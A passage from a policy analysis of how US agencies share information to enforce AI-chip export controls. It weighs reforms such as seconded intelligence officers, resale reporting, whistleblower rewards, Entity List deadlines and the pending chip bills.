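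The legal objection concerns BIS's authority. ECRA lets BIS control goods, software and technology, and BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the assumption that it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS can reply that it is still regulating the chips, and that it has always been able to make a hardware licence depend on how the hardware is used. That argument is fairly strong for a new shipment, but weaker for a foreign operator that imported its chips lawfully and has merely accepted a new customer.

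BIS asserts that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. It says that if a Chinese company was using more than half of a data centre's computing power, the chips were "for" that company and needed a licence. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's claims about past deployments as contestable. BIS advises companies that broke the earlier requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. The government could learn a great deal from those disclosures about who rented what, but companies that relied on the earlier advice have little incentive to report something they thought was legal.

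BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies need their licences four weeks later, so they will have to apply and name their customers before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

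## Institutional designs for better sharing

The licence applications due by February 2027 should give BIS the names of many Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Its staff will then need to find out what other agencies know about those companies, and its leaders will have to decide what to do. Most reform proposals aim to help the staff by moving people, records or reporting duties closer to BIS. A few would limit how long Commerce can delay a decision.

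### Intelligence officers inside BIS

Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, writes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that BIS receives intelligence through one-off emails, briefing books and calls. He proposes that about ten people from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Treasury's financial intelligence arm and the agency that analyses satellite imagery should work alongside BIS enforcement staff every day.

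Suppose a licensing officer has doubts about a Malaysian data-centre company. A CIA analyst working in the same building could search the CIA's systems that afternoon. If the search found an ORCON report, the analyst would know whom to call and could negotiate a tearline that kept the company's name. The analyst could also ask the CIA to collect information it lacked. This arrangement would mainly help with information that an agency has kept to itself or stripped of useful detail.

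The plan would cost little. Chung says it needs only written agreements between the agencies, and that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could lend secure rooms. In 2022, CSIS estimated that classified space for 48 new BIS enforcement staff would cost $1.2 million a year. At that rate, space for ten staff would cost about $250,000 a year.

Treasury offers a precedent. After the September 11 attacks, it built up its own ability to find terrorist money, and it has had an office within the US intelligence community since 2004. Commerce has no such office. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for Commerce to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls, though Chung complained that the plan lacked details. BIS does not appear to have announced a standing team of seconded officers since then.

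Companies might tell BIS less if they thought intelligence analysts were reading their files. Chung proposes keeping companies' compliance reports away from those analysts and having inspectors general check the separation. That should reassure exporters, but it would stop analysts from seeing some of the tips most useful to combine with intelligence. A partial solution could be to let analysts search the reports for a foreign buyer's name without seeing which company had reported it.

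Seconded officers would still need the originating agency's consent to release a report, and they could not make Commerce act on it. In the Megaspeed case, they might have told the investigators about Alice Huang's contacts with Chinese intelligence, but Commerce's leaders reportedly already knew that other departments wanted to list the company.

### A common data platform

CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* reported in 2022 that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, and that the government databases they used crashed routinely. It proposed software that could connect hundreds of billions of government and public records. The software might show, for example, that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe has the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. In a chip case, it could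 show that a new buyer in Johor shares a director with a company BIS refused last year.

CSIS estimated that relatively modest investments could make analysts five to ten times as productive. It based its cost estimate on similar projects at other agencies, but the productivity figure is a forecast, and nobody has measured such a gain at BIS.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Technology and analytical staff, for five years | $25 million |
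| 48 more enforcement positions | $18.4 million |
| Classified space for those positions | $1.2 million |
| Total | $44.6 million |

The enforcement positions matter because CSIS found that analysts were already identifying more suspects than agents could inspect, so better software alone would only lengthen the queue. BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 rose by about $44 million, almost exactly what CSIS had recommended, but the increase was for the whole bureau. The Commerce Screening System, set up in 2024, automates one of the searches, but GAO's 2025 audit still found licence records scattered across several systems.

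A shared data platform works best for unclassified records that agencies hold separately. It cannot restore a name that an intelligence agency has removed, and it puts more data within reach of a thief or a disloyal employee.

### A joint centre with its own analysts

The Export Enforcement Coordination Center has 25 partner agencies, but Chung says it has been reduced to checking whether their cases conflict. He proposes adding teams to identify smuggling networks, a unit to vet foreign buyers, and analysts who work with the government's AI specialists and with industry.

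The centre could then start a case instead of waiting for an agency to submit a name. An analyst might begin with a customs alert about a Texas trading firm, find a bank report about its payments from Hong Kong, and ask an intelligence officer about the payer. The centre would send BIS and the FBI a single file that recorded the source of each suspicion. This would help them avoid counting one tip twice, which would be hard if each agency analysed only its own records.

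Chung gives no cost for the expanded centre. Experienced staff might be harder to get than money, since an agency with few good chip analysts has little reason to lend one. He suggests giving export enforcement a higher priority in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the classified list that guides intelligence spending. Even so, agencies could send junior people and withhold their best cases. The centre would have more influence if it had its own permanent posts and a right to search partners' records, with exceptions for named sources.

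### Regional units with foreign customs officers

American analysts won't see most Malaysian import records unless a Malaysian official looks them up. A regional unit might seat customs officers from Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan beside BIS and Homeland Security staff. If BIS learned that 400 servers had left Taiwan for Johor, the Malaysian officer would check whether they had arrived and whether anyone had applied for an export permit. The officer would search under Malaysian law and could share only what it allowed.

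There are precedents for hosting foreign officers. Joint Interagency Task Force South, a US military-led unit in Florida that tracks drug shipments, hosts liaison officers from about 20 countries, who can pass a lead directly to their own authorities. Singapore and Malaysia have hosted American customs officers since the early 2000s under a programme to screen containers bound for the United States.

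However, every country in the drug task force treats cocaine smuggling as a crime, whereas Singapore does not enforce controls that the United States imposes alone. A seconded officer might be unable to open a case, or might face pressure at home for helping the United States. The unit could at first pursue only conduct that local law already covers, such as lying to a supplier in Singapore or exporting American chips without a permit in Malaysia. It could also compare serial numbers before anyone alleged a crime.

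The unit would need money for salaries and secure offices. It would be well suited to collecting foreign records and turning American suspicions into requests that a local investigator can use. It would be a poor place for the most sensitive intelligence, because sharing a suspect's name with three governments gives more people a chance to warn the suspect.

### A duty to report sales and resales

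If the law required sellers to report every sale of advanced chips to BIS, the agency could track the chips from one owner to the next. A distributor reselling 100 servers would file their serial numbers, the buyer's name and the new address. An inspector who later found one of those servers elsewhere would know whom to question. US arms rules go further and generally require foreign buyers to get US approval before they resell controlled weapons.

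The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to build such a record but would not require it to. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under it, the department "may" record the location and current end-user of each covered chip sent abroad. It may also require anyone involved in the chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security to supply that information.

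The amendment also directs Commerce to issue a final rule, within a year of enactment, requiring security mechanisms that can show whether exported chips have been diverted. The mechanisms can include location checks, regular inventories and on-site audits. The amendment says the rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) had said Commerce "shall" require notifications from licence holders.

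The change of verb could matter in a case like Megaspeed, where Nvidia suspected the company of hiding boxed servers but may not have told BIS at the time. If an audit of those servers had been required, a blocked inspection would have left them unaccounted for, and under a mandatory reporting rule someone would probably have had to tell BIS. If Commerce leaves reporting out of the rule, a supplier could still keep such a suspicion to itself.

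The November 2026 rule on remote access is no substitute, because its monthly reports cover only certain exempt sales.

Dishonest resellers will not report their sales, so the cost of the paperwork will fall on honest ones. A missing report would still help an investigator who found the chip, because the last registered owner would have to explain where it went. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said on November 30 it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its location-tracking software. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The announcement weakens the second objection, though it doesn't show that the software will defeat a determined smuggler.

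ECRA's confidentiality clause would apply to the records, so BIS would generally have to keep them from the public but share anything relevant with other enforcement agencies.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees often know that an order is false before any agency does, and the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay them to report it. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting platform, and people whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would bar employers from retaliating against whistleblowers. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days.

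The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. As of June, the House had not yet acted on it, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket (2025).

Fines would pay for the rewards. BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in fiscal year 2025. If whistleblowers had prompted every case and BIS had collected every dollar, they would have received between $32 million and $97 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays similar percentages for tips about financial fraud, has awarded more than $2 billion since its programme began. This is good evidence that rewards encourage insiders to report, although the commission usually deals with companies that can pay large fines.

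A front company in Malaysia with no assets may pay no fine, so its bookkeeper would have little financial reason to report it. The incentive is stronger for employees of large manufacturers and distributors, whose records could help identify the front companies anyway. Congress could also allow a fixed payment to the tipster when a tip leads to seized chips but no fine.

BIS would have to identify credible tips without dismissing those motivated by a grudge, since some will be accurate, as Kumagai's account of the Toshiba Machine sale largely was. The 60-day deadline would make a credible report harder to ignore, but meeting it would take time from agents who already have 26 cases each. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties from awards, so a BIS agent would not receive one for exposing a stalled case.

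### Deadlines for the Entity List

None of these designs would have forced Commerce to list Megaspeed. A change to the End-User Review Committee's procedure might have.

A fixed timetable could give the chair ten days to circulate any proposal from a member agency, keep the members' existing 30 days to vote, and then give BIS 30 days to publish an addition. A proposal made on March 1 would lead to a published listing by May 10 unless the members voted it down or someone appealed. For Megaspeed, this timetable would have started only when a member made a formal proposal, and no member is publicly known to have made one.

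Deadlines often fail if nothing happens when officials miss them. The 90-day limit on licence applications, for example, has not prevented much longer waits. Publication by default would be stronger than a deadline alone. Thirty days after the committee approved a name, the notice would go to the Federal Register without another signature from Commerce.

BIS used a similar default in its 2022 policy on blocked end-use checks. Checks in China then rose sharply, though probably not only because of the policy.

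This reform would need few extra staff, but it could harm foreign policy. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth minerals at a time the president had not chosen. The president could keep the power to postpone a listing for 60 days at a time if he gave the relevant committees of Congress a confidential written reason each time. This would let him put trade first while making him responsible for the delay.

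A member might also vote against a listing, or avoid proposing one, because it could no longer count on Commerce to delay publication. The Solarz amendment may have similarly discouraged candour about Pakistan's bomb programme. Default publication would also make mistaken listings more serious, since removing a company takes a unanimous vote. Letting a majority remove a company would be a sensible part of the same reform.

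### Written refusals and outside review

A new rule could require an intelligence agency that refuses to release a buyer's name to keep a classified record of what Commerce asked for, why release would endanger a source, whether a tearline would be enough, and when the agency will reconsider. Commerce would keep a similar record when it decided not to send an "is informed" letter or publish a listing.

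Writing down the reasons for a refusal would take perhaps an hour. It might lead to the release of a few names, because an official who had to explain a refusal might find a safe way to approve the request. Existing rules similarly let officials who hold classified information challenge its classification, and an interagency panel hears appeals.

Officials can also write reasons that mean very little, as licence reviewers sometimes did when they recommended denial only to obtain documents. Someone outside the two agencies would therefore need to read a sample of the written reasons.

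The inspectors general of Commerce and the intelligence agencies, who act as internal watchdogs, could trace 50 refused requests through both sets of files, with access to secrets that YMTC's lawyers cannot see. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set a precedent for such joint work by requiring inspectors general from seven parts of the government to report together every two years on how well agencies shared information about cyber threats. Commerce's inspector general has already prompted BIS to deal with overdue checks in China.

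Inspectors general work slowly, and usually after the chips have moved. They can recommend a listing procedure but cannot publish a name themselves. The president can also remove them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. Their reports would be more useful if Congress received them at the same time as the agency.

### What Congress sees

The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which became law in August 2025, requires BIS to report to Congress each year on certain licence applications. These are applications for companies on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users that are in China or another arms-embargoed country. The first report was due in August 2026. BIS has to give the applicant, item, value, end-user and decision for each application, along with the results of end-use checks, but the public gets only totals.

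The transparency law's annual reports could reveal a pattern, such as repeated approvals for one Chinese university. However, Congress will see most decisions months after BIS makes them, and the law does not cover every buyer that worries another department. On November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast released records showing that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. None of the chips had shipped by May. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law uses two other lists, so the annual reports might not have included the Tencent approvals.

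The AI OVERWATCH Act, as set out in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), would require BIS to send two congressional committees the application and proposed licence at least 30 days before approving a covered chip sale to a Chinese-headquartered company. The package would include every licence condition, so Congress would have a copy to compare against if BIS later removed one.

BIS would also have to certify that the US government has "no information indicating" that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. To sign this honestly, an official would have to ask other agencies what they knew. If an agency withheld a damaging report, the official would be signing a false statement. The submission would include a technical assessment and, where applicable, an alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence, so lawmakers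 could see some disagreements that now stay inside the executive branch.

A certification still depends on the honesty of the officials who prepare it, as the presidential assurances about Pakistan's nuclear programme suggest. Officials under pressure could interpret "information" narrowly or avoid asking the intelligence agencies a precise question.

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a complaint that the bill would make it harder for Trump to position the United States against China. Mast replied that chips mattered for warfare and should face restrictions like those on arms sales. The comparison suggests that Trump would keep most of his freedom, because Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Congress has never stopped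 an arms sale that way.

The bill leaves two important gaps in information sharing. Its notice requirement covers buyers headquartered in China, so it would not obviously have applied to Megaspeed, which called itself a Singapore company. The bill would also exempt some overseas data centres run by "trusted" American companies from licence requirements. BIS would therefore receive fewer applications from those companies, although they would have to pass annual audits or attest that they comply.

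### Where the chip bills stand

The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act seem likely to become law in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to Roll Call and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker needed to approve their inclusion, people familiar with the talks told Eastland. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

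The final wording may differ from the June amendments, though Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little in the negotiations. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had earlier added provisions on overseas data centres to AI OVERWATCH without endorsing the bill. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent. This difference has little effect on the provisions about information.

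The Remote Access Security Act, whose future is less certain, would amend ECRA so that BIS could require licences for remote use of controlled chips and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*), but it had not cleared the Senate by November 17 (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). Wise's summary mentions no duty to share records among agencies. The bill would help sharing mainly by letting BIS demand customers' names with less risk that a court would find the demand beyond its powers. The data-centre provisions in AI OVERWATCH may partly do the same.

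A fourth bill, from Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim, would increase BIS's funding and create technical advisory committees whose members sign non-disclosure agreements (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). The committees could bring outside expertise into reviews of the rules, but this would not give the reviewing agencies access to BIS's files.

### What happened after 2001

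The United States has tried many of these designs in counterterrorism. By early 2000 the CIA knew that one future September 11 hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not get them onto a watch list until August 2001. After the attacks, Congress loosened the limits on sharing grand jury and intelligence material. In 2004 it created the position of Director of National Intelligence and gave a statutory basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies work together.

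In 2003, GAO counted 12 terrorist and criminal watch lists at nine agencies. The government then consolidated its terrorist watch lists, so border officers no longer had to rely on the right agency to alert them. Export enforcement still has no equivalent for suspected chip smugglers who have not been publicly listed.

Agencies can share information without understanding it. In November 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's father warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him, and American agencies held other intelligence about the plot. Abdulmutallab still boarded a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day with a bomb, which failed to explode properly. A White House review found that analysts had access to the important information but had not connected it. A misspelling of his name had also led the State Department to believe he had no valid visa. A common platform for export control would need good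 matching software and someone responsible for following up on each match.

New centres could also produce a lot of poor work. The Department of Homeland Security supported state and local "fusion centers" so that police and federal agencies could share information. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft reports from these centers. The department had never published 188 of them, often because they lacked useful information or risked violating civil liberties rules. The department disputed the subcommittee's broader criticism, but the unpublished drafts show why counting reports or partner agencies would be a bad way to measure a chip centre's success.

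Wider access made leaks larger. The State Department had put diplomatic cables on a classified military network so that other agencies could read them. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 of the cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department then cut the network's access to its cable database, which reduced both the risk of leaks and the amount of sharing. In 2022 and 2023, Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group, including many that had nothing to do with his work.

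These leaks are a stronger argument against giving thousands of people a searchable archive than against seconding ten officers to BIS. A platform could hide source details, log every search and require a case number to open a file. Hit/no-hit matching would reduce exposure further, because most users would learn only whom to ask. But these precautions take time, and a shipment might leave while an officer waited for permission.

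"Partly" in the table means that a design helps with some cases or depends on another agency's cooperation.

| Design | Nobody collected the information | An agency kept it | It arrived in an unusable form | Officials did not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officers inside BIS | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common data platform | No | Yes, for records agencies agree to connect | Partly | No |
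| Joint centre with analysts | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regional units | Yes, for foreign records | Partly | Yes | No |
| Duty to report sales and resales | Yes | Partly | Yes, if reports include serial numbers | No |
| Whistleblower rewards | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Deadlines for listing votes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Publication by default | No | No | No | Yes, after a majority vote |
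| Written reasons for refusal | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Inspector general's review | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Annual licence reports to Congress | No | No | No | Partly |
| Certification before a licence | No | Partly | No | Partly |
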